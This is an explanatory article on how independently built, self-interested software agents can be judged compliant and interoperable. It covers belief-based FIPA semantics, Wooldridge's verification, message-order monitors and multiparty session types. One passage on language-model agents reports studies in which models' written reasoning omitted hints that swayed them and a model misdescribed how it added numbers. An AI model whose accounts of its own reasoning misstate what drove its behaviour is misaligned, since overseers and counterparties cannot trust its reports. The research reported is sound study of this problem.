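# Compliance and interoperability of autonomous agents that are independently designed and independently motivated

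## What it means for separately built agents to comply and to interoperate

A software agent is a program that keeps running, perceives its surroundings, chooses its own actions and can refuse a request. An ordinary software component can't refuse; it performs any operation that another component calls. People and companies use agents to buy goods, book travel and manage supplies, and these agents often encounter agents that somebody else built. Compliance here means that an agent does what the others expect of it, and interoperability means that the agents can work together.

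Suppose Alice wants a copy of *Brave New World*. Her purchasing agent contacts the selling agent of a bookseller, EBook, which asks $12 for the book. Neither agent can see the other's program, so each must rely on the messages it receives and, in the end, on whether the book or the payment arrives. *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Chopra, 2009) uses this purchase to illustrate its definitions and describes the two agents as heterogeneous and autonomous.

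Heterogeneous means independently designed. The two agents have different builders and need not share any internal structure. Alice's might be a short list of rules, and EBook's a large language model with access to a stock database. Autonomous means independently motivated. Alice's agent serves Alice, who would like to pay less, and EBook's agent serves EBook, which would like to charge more. An agent can be simple and still be autonomous in this sense. Chopra and Singh, in their textbook chapter *Agent Communication* (2011), compare a simple bidding agent, whose owner enters a shopping list and some maximum prices, with a sophisticated one that works out both from its owner's correspondence. They count both agents as autonomous because nobody else in the auction controls what either one does.

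Design autonomy is the builder's freedom to construct an agent in any way, and execution autonomy is the agent's freedom to choose its own actions while running. Either can exist without the other. Two people with the same web browser behave differently online, and two people with different browsers may do the same things. Communication rules can limit either freedom. A standard that required every agent to store an explicit list of beliefs would limit design autonomy by excluding builders whose programs have no such list. A standard that required every agent to be helpful and sincere at all times would limit execution autonomy. Alice's agent, for example, might have to disclose the most she would pay, which would leave it unable to bargain for her.

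An agent is opaque if those who deal with it cannot see its program, memory and reasoning. Businesses often want this. A2A is an open standard by which one agent delegates work to another. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents opacity as a benefit of the standard, because companies can let their agents collaborate and still protect their data and proprietary logic. EBook likewise does not want customers to see how far it would drop its price.

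### Protocols, roles, policies and runs

The two agents can share a protocol, which is a published specification of the messages that parties may exchange and, in some approaches, of what those messages mean. Chopra and Singh (2006) set out a small protocol for purchases in *Producing Compliant Interactions*. The customer asks for a quote, and the merchant either makes an offer or reports that the item is unavailable. The customer accepts or rejects the offer. If the customer accepts, the goods and the payment follow, in either order.

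Customer and merchant are roles, or parts that agents play in the protocol. Roles make a protocol reusable because any agent that can play the customer can in principle deal with any agent that can play the merchant. An agent may also play several roles at once. For example, the buyer in an ordering protocol is usually the receiver in a shipping protocol and the payer in a payment protocol.

A run is one possible course of the interaction from start to finish. The purchase protocol has four runs: the merchant has no book to offer; the customer rejects the offer; the book arrives before the payment; or the payment arrives before the book. Which run occurs depends partly on each agent's policy, its private rules for choosing among the moves the protocol allows. A merchant may insist on cash for discounted goods, and a customer may prefer to pay early so that the expense falls in the current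 tax year, but neither has to tell the other why.

Policies also lead agents to do things that the protocol's designers did not foresee. Alice's agent might send EBook a reminder when the book is late, although the protocol contains no reminder message. Chopra and Singh point out that the number of such deviations is potentially infinite. A protocol that listed them all would be unwieldy, and a separate protocol for each would create too many niche standards. Chopra and Singh prefer a few general protocols and some tolerance for deviations, which requires a way to tell harmless deviations from harmful ones.

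### Conformance, compliance and interoperability

An agent's design is conformant if everything the agent could do fits its role in the protocol. The agent is compliant if what it actually did met what others expected of it. A set of agents is interoperable if together they meet the expectations they place on each other. People might describe all three as "following the protocol", but any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

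EBook's builder left an extra path in the program, on which the agent ships a free book to a customer who never ordered one. Chopra and Singh class a merchant with such a path as nonconformant, yet able to interoperate with an ordinary customer. Alice's purchase does not use that path. Her agent asks for an offer, EBook makes one, her agent accepts, the book arrives and then she pays the $12, so this run complies.

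Now suppose that both designs are sound and the two agents can complete a sale together. The book arrives, but then the server hosting Alice's agent breaks down. The deadline passes and EBook has not been paid, which is a failure of compliance but not of interoperability.

Two agents can comply with a protocol and still fail to interoperate. This happens if Alice's agent pays only after delivery and EBook's agent ships only after payment. The protocol permits both policies, but the agents wait for each other indefinitely. Neither has broken a promise, because each owed its part only once the other had acted.

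These verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the definitions. Chopra and Singh compare what the parties owe each other at each stage of a run, and do not require an agent's messages to match the protocol word for word. A customer that sends reminders still conforms, because a reminder doesn't change what anyone owes. A customer designed to keep the goods and never pay does not conform.

Their hardest case is a customer that receives the goods, asks for warranty information and will pay only when the answer comes. A merchant that has never heard of warranty requests ignores the message. The customer then doesn't pay the money it owes, so a failure to interoperate has caused a failure to comply. The 2006 paper nevertheless treats the customer's design as conformant, on the grounds that ruling it out would be too restrictive and that agents can detect the mismatch and negotiate before they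 begin. In 2009 Singh and Chopra defined conformance more tightly, requiring an agent's role to meet every expectation placed on the protocol's role and to expect nothing more of others than the protocol's role does. The warranty customer fails that test. The tighter definition suits a builder who wants to swap one conforming agent for another without surprises, while the looser one leaves more room for private policy.

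The two papers also treat interoperability differently. The earlier one focuses on waiting and blocking, and by its test a customer who never pays cannot interoperate with a merchant who waits for the money. The later one adds agreement about who owes what. It describes a buyer who interoperates but refuses to pay, even though it knows it must.

### Levels of agreement

Agents can agree on a protocol more or less deeply. Four levels matter for Alice's purchase:

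- encoding, where the bytes that one agent sends reach the other and turn back into the same text;
- syntax, where both agents expect the same fields in a message, so that 12 is read as the price and not as the number of copies;
- grammar, where both accept the same sequences of messages, such as an acceptance after an offer; and
- meaning, where both take a message to have the same consequences.

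The upper levels do not follow from the lower ones. In Chopra and Singh's textbook chapter, a sample protocol lets the seller send an updated offer even after the buyer has accepted the first. Suppose the seller, EBook, does this and raises the price to $15. The message is well formed, and the protocol permits it at that point. If an offer binds the seller, EBook has cancelled one promise and made another, but if an offer only reports the current price, EBook has broken no promise. Both conventions exist in commerce. A shop's price quote is normally an offer to sell, while a stock quote reports the price of the last trade.

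Current protocols are strongest at the lower levels. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 of them and found mature support for transport and message structure, but few gave agents explicit ways to clarify a request, share context or verify that they had understood each other. They give the example of a human travel agent who, when told to book a flight to Springfield, would ask which Springfield. Because the survey rates written specifications, it doesn't measure how well deployed agents cope. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) similarly describes a flight-booking message that any agent familiar with the protocol can parse, although the protocol doesn't define what "New York" refers to.

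Chopra and Singh acknowledge that systems often work without a shared specification of what messages mean. They explain that the designers have usually agreed offline on how to interpret each message and built that interpretation into their agents. The agents then depend on a private understanding between their builders, so a newcomer who has only the published protocol cannot join on equal terms.

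### Why ordinary testing does not carry over

A company that writes both halves of a system can test them together before release, because it owns both programs, can read their source code and knows what result it wants. None of these three conditions holds for Alice and EBook.

The agents have no common owner. In a standard method for completing a transaction across several databases, a controller collects their votes and then instructs each one to commit or abort, and each database does so. Nobody can instruct EBook's agent this way. If EBook replaces its agent overnight, the builder of Alice's agent cannot forbid the change and may first learn of it from a failed purchase.

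The agents also do not share source code. An analyst with their full specifications can check conformance and interoperability without running them. Compliance is harder to check. Singh and Chopra observe that one can verify it for a particular run, but that a general proof requires every agent's specification and correct assumptions about the environment, which an open system does not supply. A hundred successful trial purchases show what EBook's agent did on those occasions, but not what its policy prescribes when the book is scarce. A single developer who built every agent correctly could give firmer guarantees, but Chopra and Singh consider such a system effectively centralised and of very limited value.

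Testing is also harder when agents share no goal, because a test needs a right answer. If EBook's agent declines to sell at $12 because demand has risen, Alice's tester will record a failure and EBook's tester will record a success, and both may be correct. A standard that serves both parties has to be based on what each has given the other reason to expect, which depends more on the protocol than on what either side wants.

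### From KQML to A2A

Researchers have worked on common languages for agents for more than three decades. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) appeared in the early 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, followed with a language that defined messages by their senders' beliefs and intentions. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) say FIPA failed to spread on the open web because it was complex and poorly suited to the web's simple, stateless exchanges. They add that in the Agentcities experiments even agents that met the standard needed side agreements before they could work together. In the 2000s the Semantic Web movement tried to put the meaning into the data instead, using machine-readable labels, but these were too expensive to maintain. Large language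 models later made it possible to interpret messages without such labels. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024, and Google launched the A2A protocol in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A that August, and the first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that it moved in August 2026 to the foundation that also houses MCP.

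### Four views and three questions

This history has produced four views of how to judge an agent's dealings with others. One example shows how much they differ. Suppose that a protocol requires delivery before payment, but Alice's agent pays first and sends EBook a message reporting the payment.

If agents are judged by their beliefs, the message was proper as long as Alice's agent believed that it had paid. If they are judged by the order of their messages, the agent violated the protocol, even if EBook welcomes the payment. A third view judges agents by their public commitments, and by that standard Alice's agent did nothing wrong, because it has done all that it could owe. The most recent view requires only a thin shared interface, such as A2A, and leaves the language model behind EBook's agent to work out what an early payment means and how to respond.

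These views differ on three questions: whether agents that each follow the protocol will work together, what an outsider can verify about an agent whose workings are hidden, and why an agent with its own motives would comply at all. Alice, for example, would be better off with both the book and the $12.

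## Judging an agent by what it believes and intends

Mentalist semantics defines a message by the beliefs and intentions of the agent that sends it. If EBook's agent tells Alice's agent that *Brave New World* is in stock, this view judges the message by whether EBook's agent believes it. KQML and the FIPA language both came to use this kind of semantics. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) lists them as the only two fully specified languages for agents at the time.

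### Messages as actions

The approach grew out of speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle set out in the 1960s. They observed that people often act by speaking. When a justice of the peace declares a couple married, the declaration marries them. Requests and promises are also actions, although their effects are smaller.

In 1979 Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault brought the theory into computing by treating a speech act as an action that a program can plan. Planning programs described an action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects. To open a door, for example, a robot must be next to it, and afterwards the door is open. Cohen and Perrault described speech acts in the same way, but the preconditions and effects were largely states of mind. Around 1990 Cohen and Hector Levesque added a logic of rational agency, in which an intention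 is roughly a goal that an agent keeps until it reaches the goal or decides that it can't.

These ideas raised the hope that agents could converse without a fixed script. In the earlier example, the merchant ignored the customer's question about a warranty because its protocol contained no such message. If both agents instead understood one general message for asking whether something is true, the merchant's agent could work out from its definition that the customer doesn't know whether the book has a warranty and wants to find out. It could then search the messages it can send for one that would let the customer know, and send it. Nobody would have to foresee questions about warranties, and the same general message would also work for booking a hotel.

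*Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, submitted in 1997, offered a theory of this kind. Its ARTIMIS model formalizes rational interaction without assuming what kind of party is at the other end, so a human user counts as another agent.

The list of message types could also stay short. *FIPA-ACL Specifications*, a summary of the standard, lists 22, some of which can be defined using others. *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2004) shows how an agent could bid for a job using only "inform", the message type for giving information. The bidder informs the manager that it will intend to do the job if it comes to believe that the manager intends it to. The manager accepts by informing the bidder that it does intend the bidder to do the job. An agent that understands "inform" and can reason about intentions therefore needs no separate definition of a bid.

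### KQML's "tell" and FIPA's "inform"

A KQML message has an outer part that names its type, sender and receiver, and an inner part that holds the content, in whatever language the two agents share. In an example from Labrou and colleagues, an agent asks a stock server for the price of an IBM share, and the server replies with a "tell" message whose content gives the price as 14.

For its first few years, KQML had only an informal and partial account of what its message types meant. Dialects multiplied, and KQML implementations generally could not work with one another. Many researchers blamed the missing definitions. Labrou and colleagues thought the lack of incentive mattered more, since research groups gained little by making their systems work with those of other groups.

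Under the later formal definition of "tell", the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to decide whether to believe it, and the receiver must intend to decide. Afterwards the receiver knows that the sender believes the content. An agent therefore cannot use "tell" to volunteer information, although Labrou and colleagues note that a second message type without the conditions on the receiver would allow this.

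FIPA based its language on Arcol, which France Télécom had developed in the early 1990s and which had a formal semantics from the start. FIPA (2002) gave its library of message types the status of a standard five years after publishing the first version. The central message type is "inform". Labrou and colleagues state its definition as follows:

- message: ⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
- feasibility precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
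- rational effect: Bⱼφ

The letters i and j stand for the sender and the receiver, and φ is the content, such as "the book is in stock". The remaining symbols are these:

- Bᵢφ means that agent i believes φ, and Bⱼφ that agent j does.
- ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "it is not the case that".
- Bifⱼφ means that j has a definite opinion about φ, whether it believes φ or believes the opposite.
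- Uifⱼφ means that j is uncertain about φ. It leans one way or the other without having settled the question.

The precondition therefore has two parts. EBook's agent must believe that the book is in stock, which is the sincerity condition. It must also not believe that Alice's agent already has a view on the matter, firm or tentative, which prevents redundant messages. FIPA provides separate message types, such as "confirm", for a receiver that already has a view.

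The rational effect is what the sender can hope to achieve, which here is that Alice's agent comes to believe the book is in stock. This effect explains why an agent would choose the message when planning, but it isn't guaranteed, because Alice's agent may doubt what it hears. Labrou and colleagues therefore say that an agent conforms if the precondition holds whenever it sends the message, regardless of what the receiver concludes from it.

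After a "tell", the receiver knows what the sender believes, whereas after a successful "inform" it believes the content itself. Labrou and colleagues suggest approximating "tell" in FIPA's language by replacing φ with Bᵢφ. EBook's agent would then inform Alice's agent that it believes the book is in stock. They consider an exact translation between the two languages impossible in general.

### Singh's objections

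Munindar Singh criticized this approach in 1998. In one of his examples, an agent named Avi sends another agent, Bob, a message to inform him that it is raining. To judge whether Avi complied, somebody has to find out whether Avi believes that it is raining.

If Avi's program contains a list labelled "beliefs" that includes rain, one could point to the list, but most programs have no such list. Even two agents with identical lists might act differently because the rest of their programs differ, and it would then be unclear whether they believe the same things. Without a list, Avi's builder can claim that Avi has whatever beliefs suit the builder. Singh concluded that compliance would depend on how the builder documents the program, so a comment in the code declaring the program correct would be enough.

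In a second example, Avi and Bob have finished bargaining, and Avi wants to close with "Okay, so the price is $5." People say this to put an agreement on record. But Bob already believes that the price is $5, and Avi believes that he does, so the second half of the precondition fails. Avi may not send the redundant confirmation, even though both of them would find it useful.

Singh also objected that nobody can assume sincerity in a negotiation. Arcol began as a language for user interfaces, where a program deals with one person and has good reason to be truthful and helpful. Arcol agents must always tell the truth, believe each other and help each other, so Alice's agent could not bargain under those rules.

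FIPA's version is milder than this suggests, because it doesn't oblige the receiver to believe or help anyone. An agent can also bargain without lying, by offering $10 and not revealing the most Alice would pay. Alice and EBook might welcome a rule against false statements about stock or payment. But the rule restrains only agents that would have been honest anyway, because a dishonest one can't be caught. In this respect, the objection about negotiation depends on the one about Avi and the rain.

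Singh thought it was a mistake to look at the sender's mind at all. A winning bidder at Sotheby's owes the price even if they never meant to pay, because saleroom convention determines what a bid means. Singh proposed to define agents' messages by such public conventions and the commitments that follow from them.

FIPA's reasoning partly supports him. Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, explains that FIPA standardised what passes between agents, and not how they work inside, because outsiders cannot easily observe an agent's internal behaviour. FIPA nevertheless defined each message type by its sender's internal state.

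### Repairing the definition

The objection about the $5 price is easy to resolve. Paurobally and colleagues drop the second half of the precondition. They call this half the Gricean condition, after Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied the unspoken rules of conversation, and they regard it as a custom of human talk that other protocols need not follow. Without it, Avi may say that the price is $5 as often as he likes.

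They keep the sincerity condition and also assume that receivers trust what they hear. From these assumptions, they prove that one widely used protocol for assigning tasks always terminates and leaves the participants with consistent beliefs. The proof is useful to a designer whose agents are sincere and trusting, but not to Alice, who doesn't know whether EBook's agent is sincere.

*Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes how Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani, in 1999, defined a message's meaning by how agents may use it in a protocol, rather than by what the agents believe and intend. Understanding an offer, for example, means knowing what may come before and after it. Labrou and colleagues saw a similar advantage in standard conversations, which focus on the messages an agent sends rather than its internals. However, they did not regard a scripted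 conversation as a test of whether an agent conforms to the message definitions.

Labrou and colleagues observe that the logics behind these definitions often have no efficient implementation, and sometimes none at all. A programmer whose agent has no beliefs or intentions will probably ignore the formula for "inform" and follow an intuitive understanding of the word. Two such programmers may well understand each other's messages, but the formula does not help make their agents interoperable, and neither programmer can appeal to it when something goes wrong.

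### Sincerity as a claim about code

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge tried to save the approach by replacing belief with something that programs demonstrably have. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) begins with the conformance testing problem, which is to determine whether a program respects the defined semantics of a communication language whenever it communicates in that language. Checking the form of the messages is trivial, so the difficulty lies entirely in their meaning.

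Wooldridge first reads the sender's precondition as a specification. If the definition of "inform" requires the sender to believe the content, then a conformant program sends an "inform" message only when it believes the content. Computer scientists have long experience of proving that programs meet specifications, but they lacked a way to tell from a program what it believes in FIPA's sense.

He therefore turned to the theory of knowledge in distributed systems, which does apply to arbitrary programs. In this theory, a program's local state at any moment consists of the point it has reached in its code and the values of its variables. The global state of a system is the collection of the local states of all its programs.

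Agent i cannot distinguish two global states g and g′ if its own local state is the same in both, however much the other programs differ. Wooldridge writes this as g ~ᵢ g′. An agent knows φ in a given state if φ is true in every state that it cannot distinguish from that one. The formula Kᵢφ expresses this, and the rule for "inform" becomes:

doᵢ(informᵢⱼ(φ)) ⇒ Kᵢφ

The rule is that if agent i informs agent j that φ, then i knows φ. It does not require an agent to have an inner voice or a list of beliefs. Whether the rule holds depends on which states the programs can reach, which one can work out from their code.

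For example, let x be the number of copies of *Brave New World* in the records of EBook's agent, and let y be the number of copies on the shelf, which a separate warehouse program tracks. Both start at 1. While EBook's agent waits for a customer, the warehouse may sell its copy to somebody at the counter, which reduces y to 0. EBook's agent receives no notice of the sale, so x stays at 1.

| Global state | x (EBook's agent) | y (warehouse) | "x = 1" | "y = 1" |
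|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the counter sale | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| After the counter sale | 1 | 0 | true | false |

EBook's agent is at the same point in its code with the same value of x in both rows, so it cannot tell the two states apart. The statement "x = 1" is true in both rows, so the agent knows it and may tell Alice's agent that its records show one copy. The statement "y = 1" is false in the second row, so the agent doesn't know it in either row. A program that tells customers there is a copy on the shelf therefore does not conform, even if no counter sale ever takes place, because one could have.

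A builder can correct this by requiring EBook's agent to reserve the copy before it answers and barring the warehouse from selling a reserved copy. Once the reservation has succeeded, y = 1 in every state in which EBook's agent is about to answer. The agent now knows that the copy is there, so the same message conforms.

The example also shows how Wooldridge's rule differs from FIPA's. An agent that wrongly but honestly believes the book is in stock meets FIPA's sincerity condition but violates Wooldridge's rule, which requires knowledge. Knowledge in this sense cannot be mistaken, because the actual state is always among those that the agent cannot distinguish from it. Wooldridge's rule also places no condition on what the receiver already believes, so Avi's closing remark about the price causes no difficulty.

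Wooldridge's worked example is an eight-line program with one variable. It sets x to 5, promises another agent not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7, adds 1 to x repeatedly until it reaches 7, and then makes the announcement. The program keeps its promise and knows what it announces. Wooldridge describes the proof of this as straightforward but somewhat lengthy, which suggests that proofs for programs of realistic size could be very long.

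### What the check costs and what it needs

Whether a computer could do such checks depends on the logic that defines the messages. According to a summary of Wooldridge's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), whether a program respects FIPA's semantics is undecidable, meaning that no procedure could answer the question correctly for every program. The summary also describes two simpler frameworks of Wooldridge's in which the question is decidable. One uses ordinary propositional logic, whose statements combine simple facts with "and", "or" and "not". The other adds knowledge, defined by program states as above.

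The problem is co-NP-complete in both of these. One bad case shows that a program fails, but showing that it conforms may require ruling out every possible case, and the known methods can take exponential time. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Practical tools often avoid examining each combination separately, but they aren't guaranteed to.

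The 1999 language falls outside these two frameworks. It allows statements about all objects and all future times, and its variables can hold any natural number. A program with a few such variables can carry out any computation, so no general procedure can decide for every program whether it conforms. A person can still prove individual programs correct, as Wooldridge did.

Wooldridge and colleagues later built a tool that automates this checking for a restricted class of programs. A designer writes the agents in a language called MABLE and states claims about them. A model checker, a program that searches all possible runs of a system, then either confirms each claim or produces a run that violates it.

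To test sincerity, the researchers gave two agents three beliefs each, such as a = 10, and had each agent pick one at random to send. The checker confirmed that whenever the first agent sent the message that a equals 10, it believed that a equals 10. The researchers then deleted the line that gave the agent this belief and let it send messages without restriction, and the claim failed. In a second case study, of about 250 lines, a manager awarded a task to one of two bidders. Each of two properties took about six minutes to check on a 500-megahertz computer.

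MABLE can also enforce sincerity. A designer may attach the sincerity condition to the message type itself, and an agent that tries to send a message it doesn't believe will then wait until it does, or forever if it never does. This works only if every agent runs on a platform that enforces the condition, and independently designed agents don't have to.

These results apply only to finite, closed systems, so a program cannot take input from the outside world while it runs, and designers have to model the environment as another agent. Beliefs about other agents' beliefs increase the number of states so quickly that the tool generates them only where necessary. MABLE also goes back to storing beliefs explicitly, in the kind of list that Singh said most agents do not have. Its agents believe that a equals 10, for example, because a line of code adds that statement to their list. The 1999 definition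 avoids this, but Wooldridge and colleagues did not use it in the tool.

Either method needs the source code and a model of it small enough to analyse. Under Wooldridge's definition of knowledge, the analyst needs more than the code of the agent under test. Whether EBook's agent knows that a copy is on the shelf depends on what the warehouse program can do, so the analyst needs that program too. If the knowledge in question were about Alice's bank balance, the analyst would need an account of how her bank behaves.

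Wooldridge therefore answers Singh only in part. Sincerity, or something close to it, can be a definite property of a program, and a builder who owns all the relevant code can verify it before release. But Alice can't verify it in EBook's agent because she can't inspect the agent's code. She would have to rely on an auditor with access to the code, or on tests that don't need it.

### Language models that state their beliefs

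Agents that run on large language models seem different. Avi's program had no part that one could examine for a belief about the rain, but anyone can ask a language model what it believes and why it acted, and get an answer in sentences. If these answers were reliable, Alice's agent could check EBook's sincerity by asking.

However, the answer is another message. If EBook's agent could be insincere in reporting that the book was in stock, it could be equally insincere in confirming that it believes so. Asking helps only if independent evidence shows that a model's reports about itself match what produces its behaviour.

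Experiments have given reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning includes everything that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, and so had evidently been affected by the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

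In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal computation by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and both concern the reasons models give for their answers. The sincerity condition is narrower, because it concerns only whether an agent believes the content of its message. A model may be wrong about how it adds and still be right about whether a book is in stock, and the results do not show that models misreport ordinary facts of that kind. But they show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why a model sent a message, and Alice's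 agent could get only an explanation by asking.

Wooldridge's definition applies to these agents without raising any such questions. The local state of a language model consists of its fixed parameters and its input text. If EBook's stock system supplies the same text before and after the counter sale, the model cannot distinguish the two situations, so it doesn't know that a copy is on the shelf, even if it confidently says so. The definition is therefore good at exposing claims that an agent could not know to be true. Proving that a model does know something would require an argument about every text it might receive, which is too many for a search like MABLE's to cover.

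A builder can reduce the problem by surrounding the model with ordinary code. EBook's code might block any message about stock unless the warehouse has confirmed a reservation. An analyst could then verify the code without analysing the model, provided the code can detect every message that makes a claim about stock. Detection is easy if such messages have a fixed form and hard if the model writes free text. The guarantee would depend on the reservation regardless of what the model believes, but Alice would still have to trust EBook's claim that the code is there.

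## Judging an agent by the order of its messages

Alice can't inspect what EBook's agent believes, but her own agent can keep a copy of every message the two exchange. Some approaches judge agents by this record alone. The protocol specifies which messages may follow which, and an agent complies if the messages it sent fit those rules. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) treats this as the main test of an individual agent. If every agent passes, the coordination the designer wanted should follow, but a test guarantees this only if it meets further conditions.

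### A purchase as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine consists of a fixed number of states and the messages that lead from one state to another. A2A's task states form a small machine of this kind, and Chopra and Singh draw a purchase the same way. The version below puts delivery before payment.

| State | Message | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | EBook: offer | Offered |
| Offered | Alice: reject | Rejected (final) |
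| Offered | Alice: accept | Accepted |
| Accepted | EBook: deliver | Delivered |
| Delivered | Alice: pay | Paid (final) |

In the record *offer, accept, deliver, pay*, the offer moves the machine from Start to Offered, the acceptance to Accepted, the delivery to Delivered, and the payment to Paid. Paid is a final state, so the record is legal and complete.

In the sequence *offer, accept, pay, deliver*, the first two messages again lead to Accepted. The table has no row for a payment in that state, so the check fails at the third message. Alice's agent violated the protocol by sending the payment, and the later delivery doesn't change that.

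A record can also stop early. If it ends after *offer, accept*, every message is legal but the machine has not reached a final state. A monitor can report a wrong message as soon as it appears, but without a deadline it can't distinguish a late delivery from one that will never come.

Checking the order of messages takes little computation, because the monitor looks up one row for each message and remembers only the current state. Unlike the methods for testing sincerity, it needs no source code and no theory of belief. Designers can also use established notations, such as Petri nets and sequence diagrams, whose tools can verify before release that every run of a protocol ends.

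However, the check assumes there is one record. Suppose EBook's agent sends its delivery notice at 12:00 and Alice's agent sends the payment at 12:01. The notice reaches Alice's agent at 12:02, and the payment reaches EBook's agent at 12:03. EBook's record shows delivery first and passes. Alice's shows payment first and fails, although both records are accurate. *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (2019) points out that "delivery before payment" could refer to when the agents send the two messages or to when they receive them. Alice's agent complied with the rule on either reading, but not if the rule means that a customer must receive the notice before paying. Designers therefore have to specify which events the rule puts in order.

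### FIPA's interaction protocols and protocol-based semantics

FIPA defined individual messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, but it also published interaction protocols that restrict only the order of messages. In its Request protocol, an initiator asks a participant to do something, and the participant refuses or agrees. A participant that agrees must later report that it failed, that it finished, or what the result was. It may skip the agreement message unless the initiator asked for one. A participant that refuses after reporting a result violates the protocol, regardless of its beliefs.

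In lecture slides from 2012, Chopra and Singh advise keeping these protocols and discarding the belief-based semantics, which they say nobody used. JADE, a popular platform for building agents, implements the protocols.

FIPA still relied on belief to define the meaning of each message. *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language* (Pitt and Mamdani, 1999) removed this dependence with the protocol-based definitions described earlier. In the Request protocol, for example, "agree" would mean that a report of failure or success has to follow. The paper kept beliefs and intentions for a more private purpose, connecting what an agent thinks about a message's content with what it does in response.

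### Session types

A monitor finds a violation only after an agent has committed it, but session types let a builder check a program before it runs. In ordinary programming, types let a compiler reject mistakes such as adding a number to a word. A session type describes a whole conversation, so a compiler can also reject a program that sends the wrong message or sends a message at the wrong time.

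With two parties, one party's type is enough to describe the exchange, because the other's is its mirror image. If the buyer sends a title and then receives a price, the seller must receive a title and then send a price. One type isn't enough for three parties, because no single party takes part in every exchange.

Honda, Yoshida and Carbone solved this problem in 2008 in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*. The designer first writes a global type, which describes the conversation from a neutral standpoint. A procedure called projection then extracts a local type for each role. In their main example, two buyers pool their money for an expensive book. In the table below, "!" means send and "?" means receive.

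| Global type | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buyer 1 sends the title to Seller | !title | | ?title |
| 2. Seller sends the price to Buyer 1 | ?price | | !price |
| 3. Seller sends the price to Buyer 2 | | ?price | !price |
| 4. Buyer 1 tells Buyer 2 what it can contribute | !share | ?share | |
| 5. Buyer 2 sends "ok" or "quit" to Seller | | chooses | waits for either |
| 6. If "ok", Buyer 2 sends an address to Seller | | !address | ?address |
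| 7. If "ok", Seller sends a delivery date to Buyer 2 | | ?date | !date |

Each column, read downwards, is a local type. For an ordinary message, projection writes "!" for the sender and "?" for the receiver, and skips everyone else. For a choice, it writes ⊕ and the options for the role that chooses, and & and the same options for the role that hears the choice. The three results are:

- Buyer 1: !title; ?price; !share; end
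- Buyer 2: ?price; ?share; ⊕{ok: !address; ?date; end, quit: end}
- Seller: ?title; !price; !price; &{ok: ?address; !date; end, quit: end}

A role that receives no message about the choice must have the same local type under every option, because its behavior can't depend on which option was chosen. Buyer 1 meets this condition, since it has nothing left to do in either case.

Now suppose the designer wants Buyer 1 to pay its share directly to Seller if Buyer 2 chooses "ok". Buyer 1 would have to pay under one option and do nothing under the other, without hearing which one Buyer 2 had chosen. The projection is undefined, so the method rejects the protocol before anyone has written a program for it. Chopra and Singh explain that designers usually repair such protocols by adding messages that carry the missing information.

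The types do not specify how agents make decisions. For example, in the sample programs of Honda and colleagues, Buyer 1 offers half the price and Buyer 2 accepts if the remainder is at most 99, but neither rule appears in the types.

The method also checks channels, the queues through which messages travel. Buyer 2 receives two numbers from different senders, and they may arrive in either order. If both came through one queue, Buyer 2 could mistake a contribution of $30 for the price of the book. The full types therefore name the channel for each message, and the method rejects a global type in which two messages could be confused.

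### What the types guarantee about deadlock

Each builder checks their own program against its local type, without needing to see the others' programs. According to Honda and colleagues, if all the programs pass, every message is of a kind its receiver expects, the conversation follows the global type, and the programs never deadlock, so at any point they have either finished or can take another step.

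This rules out the earlier deadlock, in which Alice's agent pays only after delivery and EBook's agent ships only after payment. A global type for the sale would fix one order, so one of the two programs would fail its check.

The guarantee holds provided that all the parties can join the conversation and no program interleaves one conversation with another. Suppose Alice's agent and EBook's agent discuss payment in one conversation and shipping in another. Alice's agent waits for a receipt in the first before it confirms the address in the second, while EBook's agent waits for the address before it issues the receipt. Each conversation is sound on its own, but together they leave both agents waiting forever. Honda and colleagues conclude that if well-typed programs get stuck, the cause lies outside the structure of any single conversation.

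A program also fails the check if it stops before the end of its local type, so an agent can withdraw only where the protocol allows it. Buyer 2 may quit at step 5, but Buyer 1 can't withdraw after asking for the price.

The original proof contains an error. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Tirore, Bengtson and Carbone, 2025), which has the same main title as the original paper, gives a counterexample with three roles, p, q and r. Role p chooses one of two options and tells q which. Under the first option, q sends a yes-or-no value to r, and under the second, p sends it on the same channel. If p picks the second, it can send the value at once, and r may read it before q has read the choice. This is harmless, but the types don't allow r to read before q does. The example contradicts the original theorem about how types change as programs run, and the other guarantees depend on that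 theorem.

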